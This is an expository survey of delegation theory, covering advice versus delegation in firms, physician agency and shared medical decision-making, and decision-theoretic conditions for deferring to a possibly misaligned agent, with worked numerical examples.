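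The comparison between advice and delegation goes back to *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002), which shows that a principal should hand over control instead of asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Suppose headquarters knew that the right investment lay in a range of width 0.3. Choosing the middle would give an expected loss of 0.3²/12 = 0.0075, less than the 0.01 it would lose by trusting a manager with a bias of 0.1. Headquarters should therefore delegate to this manager only in markets it knows less well.

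Dessein also identified cases in which the principal should hand control to an intermediary whose preferences lie between those of the principal and the expert. One such case is the example with a bias of 0.3, if headquarters can't impose a cap. The manager's advice to headquarters carries no information, but a regional director with a bias of 0.15 has preferences close enough to the manager's to receive credible advice, with a boundary at 0.2. Even though the director invests 0.15 too much on average, the total loss to headquarters is 0.0658, compared with 0.0833 for guessing and 0.09 for giving the manager full control.

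A principal can let the expert propose and keep a veto. Dessein found that this compromise typically leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An expert who needs approval must consider how the principal will interpret the proposal, so the proposal partly becomes advice again.

The same difficulty threatens every form of delegation. When a manager with a bias of 0.1 asks to invest 0.6, headquarters can work out that the right amount is 0.5 and will be tempted to cut the request. If managers expect this, they will ask for more, and delegation loses the precision that made it valuable. The figures for delegation in the table therefore assume that headquarters can bind itself not to interfere. Alonso and Matouschek, in *Relational delegation*, study principals who can only partly commit, and find that for small biases it is still best to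 let the agent make any decision below a threshold. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, also allow payments. In their model, the principal could use payments to align the agent's interests completely and then delegate, but this is never the best contract.

### The right to overrule

So far we have assumed that the expert already knows the facts. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) ask what happens when someone has to discover them. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board of directors has formal authority over a company's strategy, but directors who have no time to study the managers' proposals will usually approve them, which gives the managers real authority.

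In their model, a principal and an agent can each investigate a set of projects that look identical at first. At least one would be very bad for each of them, so neither wants to pick at random. An agent who learns what the projects are worth recommends his favourite. If the principal has learned nothing, she approves it, because on average it is still good for her. If she has also learned what the projects are worth, she overrules the agent and picks her own favourite.

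Let *E* be the chance that the principal learns the facts and *e* the chance that the agent does. The agent's favourite project gives the principal, on average, a fraction α of what her favourite would, and the principal's favourite gives the agent a fraction β of what the agent's favourite would. If the principal keeps formal authority, the agent's knowledge matters only when she is uninformed, so the agent's benefit from learning is proportional to 1 − E. If the agent has the final say, the agent's knowledge always matters. An uninformed agent gets the principal's favourite if the principal is informed and no project otherwise, so the benefit from learning is proportional to 1 − βE, which is larger whenever β is below 1.

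Suppose that the principal and the agent each value their own favourite at 1, and that learning with probability *e* reduces the agent's payoff by e²/2. Suppose also that the principal's chance of learning, E, is fixed at 0.4, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.5. The agent then chooses *e* equal to 1 − E or 1 − βE.

If the principal keeps the right to decide, the agent learns with probability 0.6 and she expects 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.688. If she gives it up, the agent learns with probability 0.8 and she expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. She gains more from the agent's extra initiative than she loses by giving up control. If the agent's favourite is worth only 0.5 to her instead of 0.8, she does better by keeping authority, expecting 0.58 rather than 0.48.

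A principal can be worse off for having some chance of learning the answer herself. With α back at 0.8, a principal with no such chance would expect 0.8, because the agent would have full incentive to investigate. That is more than either figure for a principal who learns the answer 40% of the time. But a principal with an 80% chance of knowing the answer should keep the decision, since she expects 0.832 if she keeps it and 0.8 if she delegates. Aghion and Tirole accordingly predict that firms will keep decisions about the activities they know best.

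This contradicts the monitoring models, in which more checking always improves the agent's conduct. Aghion and Tirole explain that those models deal with misconduct that both sides can recognise in advance, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes. When nobody knows the right answer until someone looks for it, close supervision discourages the agent from looking. It can also discourage honesty, because a subordinate who could help the principal investigate will do so only if β is greater than *e*. In the example β is 0.5 and *e* is 0.6, so the subordinate keeps quiet. An agent with the final say, however, always gains from a better-informed principal, who can suggest something when the agent has found nothing.

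Aghion and Tirole note an exception, which they credit to a referee. If the agent already knows of a pet project that would greatly benefit the agent but harm the principal, an agent with full authority can fall back on it and has less reason to investigate alternatives. The principal can solve this by ruling out that project beforehand and delegating the remaining choices, which is Holmström's restricted delegation. Another intermediate arrangement is to make overruling the agent possible but difficult, as with impeaching a president, so that the principal intervenes only when the stakes are high.

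Aghion and Tirole think their predictions fit what firms do, though they say only more thorough studies could settle the matter. Companies tend to centralise long-term investment and union negotiations, which affect other divisions, and to leave manufacturing and purchasing to division managers. The result also depends on what the agent is learning about. Deimen and Szalay (2017) describe an expert who can choose between learning what suits the expert and learning what suits the principal. They find that in some cases asking for advice is better than letting the expert decide, because it leads the expert to learn things useful to both.

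### If the principal doesn't know the bias

Headquarters set its cap at 1 − *b*, but misjudging the manager's bias *b* does less harm than it might seem. If headquarters sets the cap at 0.9 and the bias is 0.3, the loss is 0.0633 instead of 0.054, still well below the 0.0833 from guessing. If it sets the cap at 0.7 and the bias is only 0.1, the loss is 0.0153, which is more than with no cap (0.01) but half the loss from advice. If the two biases are equally likely, the best single cap is about 0.78, with an expected loss of 0.0332, compared with 0.0313 when headquarters knows which manager it has.

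The principal also doesn't need to know whether the manager wants too much or too little. A manager who wants 0.1 too little never asks for more than 0.9, and one who wants 0.1 too much never asks for less than 0.1. Allowing anything from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore restrains both equally well.

The theory is weakened more if the principal doesn't know how likely the different facts are. He and colleagues keep the squared-error loss and the known bias but assume that the principal has no idea which values of *s* are likely, and so judges each rule by its largest possible loss. The best fixed rule then gives the agent either full discretion or none. If the bias is at most 0.5, no fixed rule does better than letting the agent choose anything between 0 and 1, with a worst loss of b². Above that, the principal should fix the decision at 0.5, with a worst loss of 0.25. The cap at 1 − b no longer helps,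 because the largest error is *b* with or without it.

Headquarters can improve the guarantee only by randomizing. With a bias of 0.5, it could impose an investment of 0.25 with probability 1/3 and otherwise let the manager choose anything from 0.5 to 1. This cuts the worst loss from 0.25 to 0.1875. The best rule cuts it to about 0.166. That rule always permits a default investment of about 0.41, never permits anything between that and 0.59, and sometimes permits a range of larger investments with randomly drawn limits. The gap keeps a manager in a weak market from investing slightly more than the default. He and his colleagues compare this to firms that leave routine budgets alone but require a project to clear a hurdle before releasing much larger sums. The gain is negligible for small biases. At a bias of 0.1, randomizing removes less than a thousandth of the worst loss.

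The rule remains optimal by the worst-case standard if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias, though someone hiring an unfamiliar expert may not know even that. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier work in which rankings, budgets and quotas, which link several decisions, protect a principal who is unsure of the agent's preferences. It also shows that, under the conditions it studies, linking decisions gains nothing in the worst case if the principal doesn't know how the facts of those decisions are distributed or related. In the two-market example, if demand is at its peak in both markets, a fixed total of 1 gives each market 0.5 when it should get 1.

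### If the agent doesn't know what the principal wants

Many experts don't know exactly what their principal would choose, unlike the manager in these models, who knows but prefers something else. Suppose the right investment is s + k, where *k* is 0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability and only headquarters knows which, perhaps because it depends on plans elsewhere in the firm. (A negative total means withdrawing money.) The manager still invests s + 0.1. That is 0.1 too little when *k* is 0.2 and 0.3 too much when *k* is −0.2, so the loss from full delegation rises from 0.01 to (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05.

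The loss from advice stays at 0.0308 because the manager reports on the market as before and headquarters adds *k* itself. Advice now does better than delegation, although neither the manager's bias nor the manager's knowledge of the market has changed. In general, uncertainty about preferences adds the variance of *k* to the loss from full delegation and nothing to the loss from advice. When *k* is known, the loss from two-message advice is 1/48 greater than the loss from delegation. Advice is therefore better once the variance exceeds 1/48, or a typical error of about 0.14 in guessing what headquarters wants.

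Limits recover much of the difference if headquarters sets them after learning *k*. It can impose a minimum of 0.3 when *k* is 0.2 and a maximum of 0.5 when *k* is −0.2. The average loss is then 0.0313, almost the same as with advice. This suggests that the case for limits holds up better than the case for full discretion, because limits make the decision reflect some of the principal's preferences.

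*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that an expert's reports can become less informative when the decision maker has some private evidence about the facts. A biased physician, for example, may give vaguer answers to a patient who has read about their condition than to one who has not.

Headquarters could also tell the manager what *k* is. If the manager wanted to serve headquarters apart from the usual bias, the loss from full delegation would go back to 0.01. But headquarters would then have a reason to misstate *k*, because if the manager believed it, it could get exactly what it wants by asking for 0.1 less.

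## Third view: a perfect agent, or an informed principal

A patient with a loyal physician can say how much they dread a long recovery, with none of the reason to misstate preferences that a headquarters has when it deals with a biased manager. Stavropoulou (2012), in *The doctor-patient relationship*, describes the standard of perfect agency that health economists built on this possibility. The patient tells the physician their preferences, and the physician maximises the patient's utility as if it were the physician's own.

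The first argument for this standard is the division of labour. A physician who has treated hundreds of similar cases can weigh the odds better than someone meeting the illness for the first time, and the patient only has to supply what they already know. Physicians also accept a duty to put the patient first, which nobody expects of a salesperson. Finally, sick people are often frightened or in pain, and Batifoulier and da Silva (2014), in *Medical altruism in mainstream health economics*, report the medical profession's argument that patients should trust someone whose judgement is not clouded by suffering.

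Unlike a paternalistic physician, a perfect agent finds out what the patient wants before deciding. In the surgery example, learning the recovery cost let a loyal surgeon raise the patient's average from 1.5 to 1.75.

### Which knowledge is easier to pass on

Gafni, Charles and Whelan, in *The physician–patient encounter* (1998), point out that another way to combine the physician's knowledge with the patient's preferences is for the physician to explain the facts and let the patient decide. They argue that in theory both models lead to the same result, so the choice between them depends largely on whether it is easier to transfer preferences to the physician or technical knowledge to the patient.

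The surgery example illustrates the equivalence. A patient who learns that the chance of success is 0.9 will accept surgery whether recovery costs 4 or 8, and one who learns it is 0.5 will accept only if the cost is 4. A surgeon who learns the cost will follow the same rule. The average rises to 1.75 whether the surgeon tells the patient the chance of success or the patient tells the surgeon the cost.

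With these numbers, misunderstandings also do equal harm whether the patient or the surgeon is the listener. Suppose the listener acts on the wrong figure one time in ten. If the patient is the listener, this matters only when recovery is hard. The patient then either declines an operation worth 1 or accepts one worth −3. If the surgeon is the listener, it matters only when the prospects are poor, and the possible losses are again 1 and 3. The average falls to 1.65 in both cases. If the listener gets it wrong one time in four, the average is 1.5, the same as if they hadn't talked.

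Gafni and colleagues think that giving patients the facts is easier than learning their preferences, "but not easy". Their example is a woman with early breast cancer deciding whether to have chemotherapy after surgery. A clinic can prepare one good account of what chemotherapy does and use it with many patients, but the physician has to discover each woman's preferences separately.

The two models also require different incentives. A perfect agent needs a reason to find out the patient's utility function, while a physician who informs needs a reason to explain the facts clearly and without bias. Both tasks take time that somebody has to pay for. Gafni and colleagues judge that contracts for informing patients are more feasible to write, partly because better "technology" exists for that task. Informing is probably also easier to check. An inspector can compare what a physician told a patient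 with the medical evidence, but would have to find out the patient's wishes to tell whether the physician understood them.

Letting the patient decide also gives some protection against a disloyal surgeon. Suppose the surgeon has a private gain from operating. If the surgeon decides after learning how hard recovery would be, then, as before, they choose wrongly only when the gain exceeds 3. If the patient decides, the surgeon might exaggerate the odds, but this changes the decision only for a patient with poor prospects and a hard recovery, for whom the operation is worth −3. The surgeon therefore benefits from lying only when the gain exceeds 3, the same threshold.

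Beyond that point, the models differ. A surgeon who decides operates on everyone, and the patient's average drops to 1. A surgeon who only advises describes every operation as promising. A patient who recognizes this can ignore the advice and rely on the average odds, for an average of 1.5. A patient who believes the advice averages 1, the same as when the surgeon decides.

Facts may not be so easy to pass on. Ubel, Scherr and Fagerlin argue in *Empowerment Failure* that medical practice often fails to empower patients because of shortcomings in how physicians communicate. *Asking the right questions*, a paper on older patients with advanced kidney disease, reports the criticism that patients who have to decide for themselves often struggle to do so. Physicians also can't explain everything, and which facts they should choose depends on what the patient cares about. In Glycopantis and Stavropoulou's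 model in *The Supply of Information in an Emotional Setting* (2011), the patient disregards the physician's recommendation if the physician has failed to understand the patient's preferences. A physician therefore needs to know something about those preferences even to inform the patient well.

### Loyalty as a weight

Economists usually represent a physician's loyalty by a single number. Galizzi, Godager and colleagues (2023), in *Economics of Healthcare Provider Altruism*, trace the approach to a 1986 model by Randall Ellis and Thomas McGuire, and give the form that most later work uses:

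physician's utility = R − C(q) + αB(q).

Here *q* is the amount of care, R is the revenue, C(q) is the cost of providing it, and B(q) is the patient's benefit. α is the weight the physician gives that benefit relative to profit. A physician with a weight of 0 cares only about profit, and one with a weight of 1 values a dollar of patient benefit as much as a dollar of profit. Economists often call a physician with a high enough weight a perfect agent.

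Suppose a patient needs physiotherapy. After *q* sessions, a little more treatment is worth 10 − *q* per session to the patient, and each session costs 2 to provide. Benefit minus cost is greatest at 8 sessions. If the clinic receives a flat fee per patient, the physician bears the cost of every session and stops when α(10 − *q*) = 2, where α is the weight the physician gives to the patient's benefit. The physician stops at 8 sessions if α is 1 and at 6 if α is one half.

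The payer can correct for the lower weight by reimbursing a share *r* of the cost. The physician then stops when α(10 − q) = (1 − r) × 2, which gives 8 sessions whenever

r = 1 − α.

This is Ellis and McGuire's result. The payer should reimburse half the cost to a physician with a weight of one half, and pay only the flat fee to one with a weight of 1. If the payer reimbursed the whole cost, any physician with a positive weight would provide 10 sessions. A fully insured patient would also choose 10, so a physician with a weight of 1 chooses what the patient would only if the patient would take the cost into account.

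The rule requires the payer to know the weight, which varies between physicians. Galizzi and colleagues review surveys, prescription records and behavioural experiments, and conclude that physicians generally behave altruistically, although some studies find large differences between individuals. *The link between physician motivation and care* (2024) likewise suggests that both altruism and financial motives affect the care medical practices provide.

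### Why the weight is not enough

A physician who gives the patient's benefit a high weight still acts on their own estimate of that benefit. Suppose the physiotherapy patient's physician overrates the value of every session by 4, perhaps because the patient minds the travelling and the pain more than the physician realises. The physician now stops when α(14 − q) = 2.

| Weight on the patient's benefit | Sessions if the physician judges the benefit correctly | Sessions if the physician overrates each session by 4 |
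|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 8 |

The most devoted physician now makes the biggest mistake, providing 12 sessions when the last two do the patient more harm than good, even ignoring cost. A physician with a weight of one third happens to provide the right number, because giving the patient's benefit too little weight offsets the error about what the patient wants. More altruism can therefore make care worse if the physician misjudges the patient's wishes.

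Even a physician who knows the patient's utility function and wants only to maximise it may choose badly, as Kőszegi shows in *Emotional Agency* (2006). In his model, patients have hopes and fears about the future, and the physician can't always tell them their test results directly. Patients then infer the results from the treatment, so the physician is tempted to choose the treatment a healthier patient would receive. But hopes and fears depend on what patients expect to happen, and patients would be better off on average, even emotionally, if the physician did not distort the treatment.

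Kindness can also interfere with informing patients. Kőszegi finds that a physician who can prove what the tests have shown shares good news but pretends not to know the results when they are bad, unless the patient's ignorance would lead to a very serious mistake.

### Is this altruism?

Batifoulier and da Silva object to giving patients' welfare a weight in the physician's utility. If a physician helps patients because their welfare adds to the physician's own utility, they argue, the physician is still pursuing personal satisfaction. They would reserve the word "altruism" for concern that doesn't depend on that satisfaction. They also distinguish ethics from altruism, since someone who helps a friend commit a murder may be acting altruistically. In their view, a physician's duty comes from the patient's objective need for care.

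They draw several awkward consequences from the economists' definition. Mathematically, the weight could be negative, which would describe a sadist. Even a physician with a positive weight seems to need sick patients to gain from helping them. A selfish patient could exploit the physician's concern by being careless. A payer who can identify the altruists will offer them weaker incentives, so selfish physicians collect a premium. The altruists may respond to this unfairness by working less. Payment may also "crowd out" a physician's existing wish to do the job well.

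Part of this criticism does not apply if the only question is whether the agent chooses what the principal would. The weight summarises how a physician trades off money against benefit to the patient, and the right treatment is the same whether the physician provides it out of duty or for satisfaction. The evidence points to positive weights, although negative ones are possible in theory. The claim that altruists need sick patients also depends on what the altruists value. Economists distinguish pure altruism, concern for the other person's welfare, from the "warm glow" of giving. A physician who enjoys treating patients needs people to treat and may overtreat them, but one who values their health would be happiest if they never fell ill.

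The premium for selfishness isn't inevitable either. The share of costs that a payer reimburses affects how much care the physician provides, but the payer can adjust the lump sum separately to make total incomes fair. Galizzi and colleagues also describe a 2013 model by Ting Liu and Albert Ma in which the most altruistic physician earns a profit if physicians don't commit to treatment decisions in advance.

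The objections about duty and crowding out are harder to answer. Any finite weight implies that enough money would persuade the physician to harm the patient, but some professionals would refuse at any price. And if payment changes the weight, a payer can't treat it as fixed when setting the reimbursement. Batifoulier and da Silva cite the disappointing results of schemes that pay physicians by measured performance.

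### Patients who don't yet know what they want

Gafni and colleagues' comparison presupposes that the patient has preferences to pass on. Emanuel and Emanuel, in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), question this. They distinguish four kinds of physician, mainly by what each assumes about the patient's values:

| Model | The patient's values | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
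| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the physician | Promotes the patient's well-being |
| Informative | Fixed, and known to the patient | Supplies facts and carries out the patient's choice |
| Interpretive | Unclear or conflicting | Helps the patient work out what they want |
| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Argues for the values most worth having |

They imagine a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer that hasn't spread to the lymph nodes. She has recently divorced and gone back to work. The paternalistic physician tells her that a few months of hardship are worth the possible extra years. The informative physician sets out the survival figures and the conflicting studies of chemotherapy, then waits for her decision. The interpretive physician gives her much the same facts but also talks with her about her life. He suggests that she wants to fight the cancer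 while keeping a healthy self-image and time outside the hospital, and that radiotherapy without chemotherapy fits those aims. He then asks whether he has understood her. The deliberative physician recommends that she join a trial of chemotherapy, partly because the results would help other women.

Emanuel and Emanuel reject the informative model mainly because people are often uncertain what they want, and can reflect on their desires and revise them. They describe a woman of 65 who had decided against more chemotherapy if her leukaemia returned. It returns a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, and she no longer knows whether to refuse. More facts about chemotherapy won't resolve her uncertainty. They think an interpretive physician may be right for her.

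The numbers in the surgery example change when the patient's preferences are unformed. Suppose the patient doesn't know whether recovery will feel like a loss of 4 or 8, and so assumes 6. Telling the patient the odds then raises the average only from 1 to 1.5. Reaching 1.75 takes a further conversation about how the patient lives and what they could bear. Both models that Gafni and colleagues compare need that conversation, because the patient hasn't yet formed the preferences that a perfect agent would need to learn.

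Emanuel and Emanuel warn that physicians with little time and little skill at interpretation may impose their own values while believing they are expressing the patient's, and that an overwhelmed patient may accept this too easily. If two physicians would lead the same patient to different values, there is also no single fully informed choice to judge them against.

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model, which moves further from an agent who serves the principal's existing preferences. They point out that physicians already try to persuade smokers to value their health more, and insist that persuasion is different from imposition. But they acknowledge the objection that physicians have no special knowledge of how much health should matter compared with other things. They also accept that other models suit other situations, such as an emergency, where the physician may have to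 decide at once, or a walk-in clinic, where there may be no chance to learn what the patient values.

### What shared decision-making combines

Shared decision-making is meant to keep the physician's judgement without taking the decision away from the patient. In *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?* (1999), Charles, Whelan and Gafni, who also compared the two earlier models, divide a decision into exchanging information, discussing it, and choosing a treatment. Under the informed model, information passes mainly from physician to patient, and the patient then deliberates and chooses alone. Physician and patient share all three steps under the shared model. The physician learns about the patient's preferences and recommends a treatment, as a perfect agent would have to. The patient learns the facts, as in the informed model, and treatment doesn't go ahead until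 both agree.

Emanuel and Emanuel complained that many accounts of shared decision-making were the informative model relabeled, because the physician supplied only facts and the patient only values. This complaint largely does not apply to the version Charles and colleagues propose, because the physician also states a preference and gives reasons for it.

Requiring agreement has the practical advantage of catching mistakes, as the surgery example shows. Some patients should decline surgery because their prospects are poor and recovery would be hard. If they decide alone and misunderstand the odds one time in ten, one in ten will have a harmful operation. If the surgeon also learns how hard recovery would be for each patient, and independently misjudges it one time in ten, both will wrongly favour operating in only one case in a hundred. In another 18 cases they will disagree, so they will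 know that something has gone wrong and that they should talk again.

This works only if the mistakes are independent and each side is willing to question the other. *Shared Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality* analyses decisions in which physicians make noisy predictions and patients misread the trade-offs. Tailoring predictions to individual patients can do harm if physicians put too much weight on noisy signals, or if patients differ little compared with the physicians' errors. When patients take part in the decision, the interaction between the two sides' errors can wipe out the benefit of tailored predictions if patients have strong preferences, but makes those predictions more valuable if their preferences are weak.

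Consultations may seldom look like the shared model. Stavropoulou describes a study by Fiona Stevenson and colleagues of 62 consultations in Britain, which found little evidence that both sides took part and exchanged information, let alone that they reached a joint decision. In *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (1999), Charles, Gafni and Whelan no longer recommend any one approach and ask physicians to be flexible, since a conversation that begins as a shared one may end with the patient ready to decide alone. They see little need for a partnership over a rash with a simple remedy, and the greatest need when the illness is serious, the outcome is uncertain and the treatments have different benefits and risks. Seriously ill patients may feel too vulnerable to begin the discussion themselves, so Charles and colleagues make starting it the physician's responsibility, while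 noting that lack of time and the way health systems pay physicians discourage such discussions.

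## Fourth view: defer where the agent is expected to do better

An agent sometimes has to decide without consulting the principal, as when a surgeon finds something unexpected during an operation. Decision theorists hold that the principal should delegate such a decision if they expect the agent's choice to turn out better than their own, even if the agent is imperfect. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that people already do this. They leave their savings to advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and their treatment to doctors who spend less time on the case than they would like.

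In the operation example, a loyal surgeon who had to guess the recovery cost averaged 1.5. Deferring to that same surgeon helps a patient who knows neither number and would average 1 alone, but not a patient who knows the recovery cost and would average 1.5 alone.

### Trusting an agent with every decision

Suppose the agent shares the principal's values and only their beliefs differ. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that deferring to an expert means preferring to give them "power of attorney". For any decision, the principal would rather use the expert's probabilities than their own, and must commit to this before learning them.

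Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with two possible states of the world, *a* and *b*, which the principal considers equally likely. If *a* is true, the agent gives it a probability of 0.8. If *b* is true, the agent gives it a probability of 0.9. The principal can choose between two bets or delegate the choice to the agent. One bet pays 1 in *a* and −1 in *b*, and the other pays the reverse. To the principal, each bet is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. In state *a*, the agent values the bet on *a* at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and takes it. In state *b*, the agent values the bet on *b* at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and takes it. The agent wins in both states, so the principal expects 1 from delegating and 0 from choosing alone.

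The principal might face many other decisions that depend on *a* and *b*. Dorst and colleagues identify the condition under which delegation is at least as good for all of them, which they call total trust. Let X be any quantity, such as the profit from an investment, and let E(X) be the agent's expectation of it, whatever that turns out to be. The principal totally trusts the agent if

the principal's expectation of X, on learning that E(X) ≥ t, is at least t,

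for every quantity X and every number *t*. The paper proves, for a finite number of possible states, that a principal is willing to delegate every possible decision exactly when total trust holds.

Total trust is enough, and the proof is simple for two options, A and B. Let X be the value of A minus the value of B. The agent picks A when it expects X to be at least 0. Total trust then implies that the principal, on learning this, would also expect A to be at least as good as B. The same holds for B, so the principal never expects to lose by leaving the choice to the agent. The proof for more than two options is harder.

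A weaker condition would not be enough. Suppose that, on learning that the agent expects an investment to return at least 10, the principal would expect it to return only 8. Suppose also that the alternative is a certain 9, and that the agent's estimate is never between 9 and 10. The agent then takes the investment exactly when the estimate is at least 10, which is when the principal would prefer the certain 9. For this decision, the principal does better by ignoring the agent and always taking the 9.

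The agent in the two-state example passes the test, because the agent's probabilities are closer to the truth than the principal's in both states. An agent who gave a probability of 0.8 to whichever state was false would fail. That agent would always take the losing bet, so delegation would be worth −1. The agent's opinion would still be useful, because a principal who heard it first could win every time by betting against it.

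### What total trust requires

Total trust covers the agent's estimates of quantities as well as the agent's probabilities for propositions. Dorst and colleagues describe a principal who trusts the agent's probability for every proposition but not the agent's estimate of every quantity. The principal gives three possible states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a gamble pays 29, −3 or −13 in those states respectively. The agent expects to gain at least 0.3 from the gamble in every state and so always accepts it, but the principal expects to lose 0.26. A principal can therefore trust an agent's probabilities without being committed to letting the agent decide whether to gamble.

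In another respect, total trust is less demanding than older theories, which required the principal to adopt the expert's probabilities on learning them. In the two-state example, the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to *a* only when *a* is true, so a principal who learned that figure would be certain of *a*. Total trust permits this, since 1 is at least 0.8. The older rule also fails for experts who doubt their own expertise. Suppose a consultant is 80% sure of being the best judge of a case. A principal who learned that this consultant is the best judge would be 100% sure of it, so they couldn't adopt all of the consultant's opinions. But if the agent has no such doubts, trusting them with every decision requires the principal to adopt their probabilities exactly.

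Dorst and colleagues also show that total trust holds exactly when the principal expects the agent's estimates to be at least as accurate as the principal's own by every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable, in their sense, if people always expect their own honest estimate to score better than any other number they could give. Squared error is one such measure. In the two-state example, the principal's probability is always off by 0.5, a squared error of 0.25, while the agent's average squared error is (0.2² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.025. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) proves the link between trust and accuracy directly for measures that score all of an agent's estimates together.

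A better score on one measure of accuracy is not enough to justify deferring. Suppose a surgeon predicts a 90% chance of success for half of all operations and 40% for the other half. When the prediction is 90%, 80% of the operations succeed, and when it is 40%, none do. A patient who knows only that 40% succeed overall, and predicts 40% every time, has an average squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.165 for the surgeon. Now consider an operation worth 1.5 if it succeeds and −8.5 if it fails, which is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 85%. The surgeon operates after predicting 90%, but the real chance is 80%, so the patient loses 0.5 on average and should keep this decision even though the surgeon is the better forecaster. The probabilities come from a counterexample in Dorst and colleagues.

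### Trusting an agent on some questions

Most people trust an expert only within the expert's field. *Local trust*, an online essay based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives the example of a weather forecaster who always puts the chance of rain at 0, 25, 75 or 100%. The principal initially puts the chance at 40%. The principal would raise this to 75% on learning that the forecast is at least 75%, but only to 70% on learning that it is exactly 75%, because the forecaster is slightly overconfident at that level. The principal should still let the forecaster decide on any bet about rain if the only alternative is to decide without the forecast.

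Suppose a bet wins 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't. The principal alone would refuse it. The forecaster accepts after a forecast of 75% or 100%, and since it rains in 75% of those cases, the average gain is 0.75 × 28 − 0.25 × 72 = 3. A principal who heard the forecast first and knew how often it rains after each one would do better. Suppose one in six of these forecasts is 100%, and it always rains after those. Since it rains in 75% of the cases overall, it must rain after only 70% of the 75% forecasts. The bet loses on average when the chance of rain is below 72%, so the principal would bet only after forecasts of 100%, for an average gain of 28/6, or about 4.7, across the same cases.

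An agent who shares the principal's values has no reason to distort advice, unlike the biased manager who inflated every figure. The principal therefore does at least as well by hearing the agent's opinion and then deciding as by delegating, if we set aside the time and effort this takes. *Deference to AI* (2025) similarly argues that people should weigh an AI system's output as part of their total evidence instead of letting it replace their own judgement. The case for delegation is strongest when the principal can't wait for advice or wouldn't know how to use it.

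### When values differ

Herrmann and colleagues extend the theory to agents with different values. Their principal is unsure of both the agent's beliefs and utility function. They prove that a principal is willing to delegate every decision only if the agent shares every strict preference between options that the principal would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and values. The principal can disagree with the agent beforehand, but must expect to agree after learning the agent's beliefs and values.

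The theorem assumes that agents know their own beliefs and values. It also makes some technical assumptions about the available options, including that any two can be combined into a third, such as "operate if the scan is clear and otherwise wait". This ability to combine options explains why the condition is so strict. Suppose that an agent with certain beliefs and values would choose B where the principal, knowing those beliefs and values, would prefer A. We can then construct two new options that lead to A and B respectively if the agent has those beliefs and values, and to the same result otherwise. Delegating the choice between them can only do harm, so a single disagreement rules out delegating every decision.

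For example, a surgeon with a private gain of only 0.1 from operating would fail the test, because some possible operation is worth −0.05 to the patient, and the surgeon would perform it. But the original example included no operation worth between −3 and 0, so a surgeon who knew how hard recovery would be made no wrong choices with any private gain up to 3. A patient who will face only those four cases can delegate to a surgeon whose interests are quite different from their own, as long as the surgeon knows this.

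Limited delegation can also make sense when the principal and agent disagree about the facts. Herrmann and colleagues describe a principal who thinks rain is 50% likely and will be able to buy a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price not yet known. The agent's probability of rain is either 0.6 or 0.4. The principal thinks the agent is far too cautious, and would take 0.6 to mean certain rain and 0.4 to mean none. At a price of 0.5, the principal expects the agent to buy only when it is going to rain, so delegating is worth 0.25 and deciding alone is worth 0. At a price of 0.9, the agent never buys, even at 0.6, when a principal who knew that probability would. But a principal who didn't know it wouldn't buy either, so delegating is no worse than deciding alone. At a price of 0.3, both would always buy, so delegating makes no difference. The principal therefore never expects to do worse by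 delegating, whatever the price.

Herrmann and colleagues, writing with AI systems in mind, suggest that full automation may be inadvisable even when a system is very capable. A principal who delegates only some kinds of decisions needs much less agreement with the agent than one who delegates them all.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Principals usually have to choose an agent before they know exactly which decisions will arise. Herrmann and colleagues say the choice then depends on the agent's accuracy, alignment and reach. Accuracy is how good the agent's beliefs are, and alignment is how closely its values match the principal's. Reach is the range of options and situations open to the agent, which may differ from those open to the principal.

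To weigh these against each other, they consider gambles that the decider can accept or decline, where declining always yields 0. The expected loss is the average amount lost through mistakes, either by accepting a losing gamble or by declining a winning one. If the principal and the agent would face the same gambles, the principal should delegate when the agent's expected loss is no higher than the principal's.

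An agent with a different reach faces different gambles, and a small loss may then simply mean that little was at stake. Herrmann and colleagues therefore also calculate an expected gain, the average size of the payoffs from winning gambles that the decider accepts. The score is

score = expected loss − expected gain,

and the principal should choose whoever has the lower score. But this can give a different ranking from expected utility. Someone who declines a gamble that was sure to win 10 scores 10, and so does someone who accepts a gamble that was sure to lose 10, although the principal ends up with 0 in one case and −10 in the other. When reach differs, it is safer to compare expected payoffs directly.

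Herrmann and colleagues' own example of reach gives the same answer either way. The principal can come across three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, and leaves the last one closed. If each box is equally likely to turn up, the principal averages 0.67. An agent with the same beliefs and values can also come across boxes worth 2.5 and 5, and so averages 1.9. The principal would gain from hiring this agent for any fee below 1.23. Herrmann and colleagues add that even an agent who wants to harm the principal can be worth hiring, if the agent's worst option is better for the principal than the principal's own best option. But greater reach can bring much worse options, such as high-stakes negotiations that the principal would never have entered.

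### An informed agent with different values

Another example in the paper involves a tradeoff between accuracy and alignment. Alice, the principal, can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get 0. She expects (−5 + 3 + 8)/3 = 2 from opening it, so if she decides alone, she always opens it. Bob, the agent, first looks into another box and learns one of the two values that Alice's box does not contain. But he values opening Alice's box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, and she doesn't know which.

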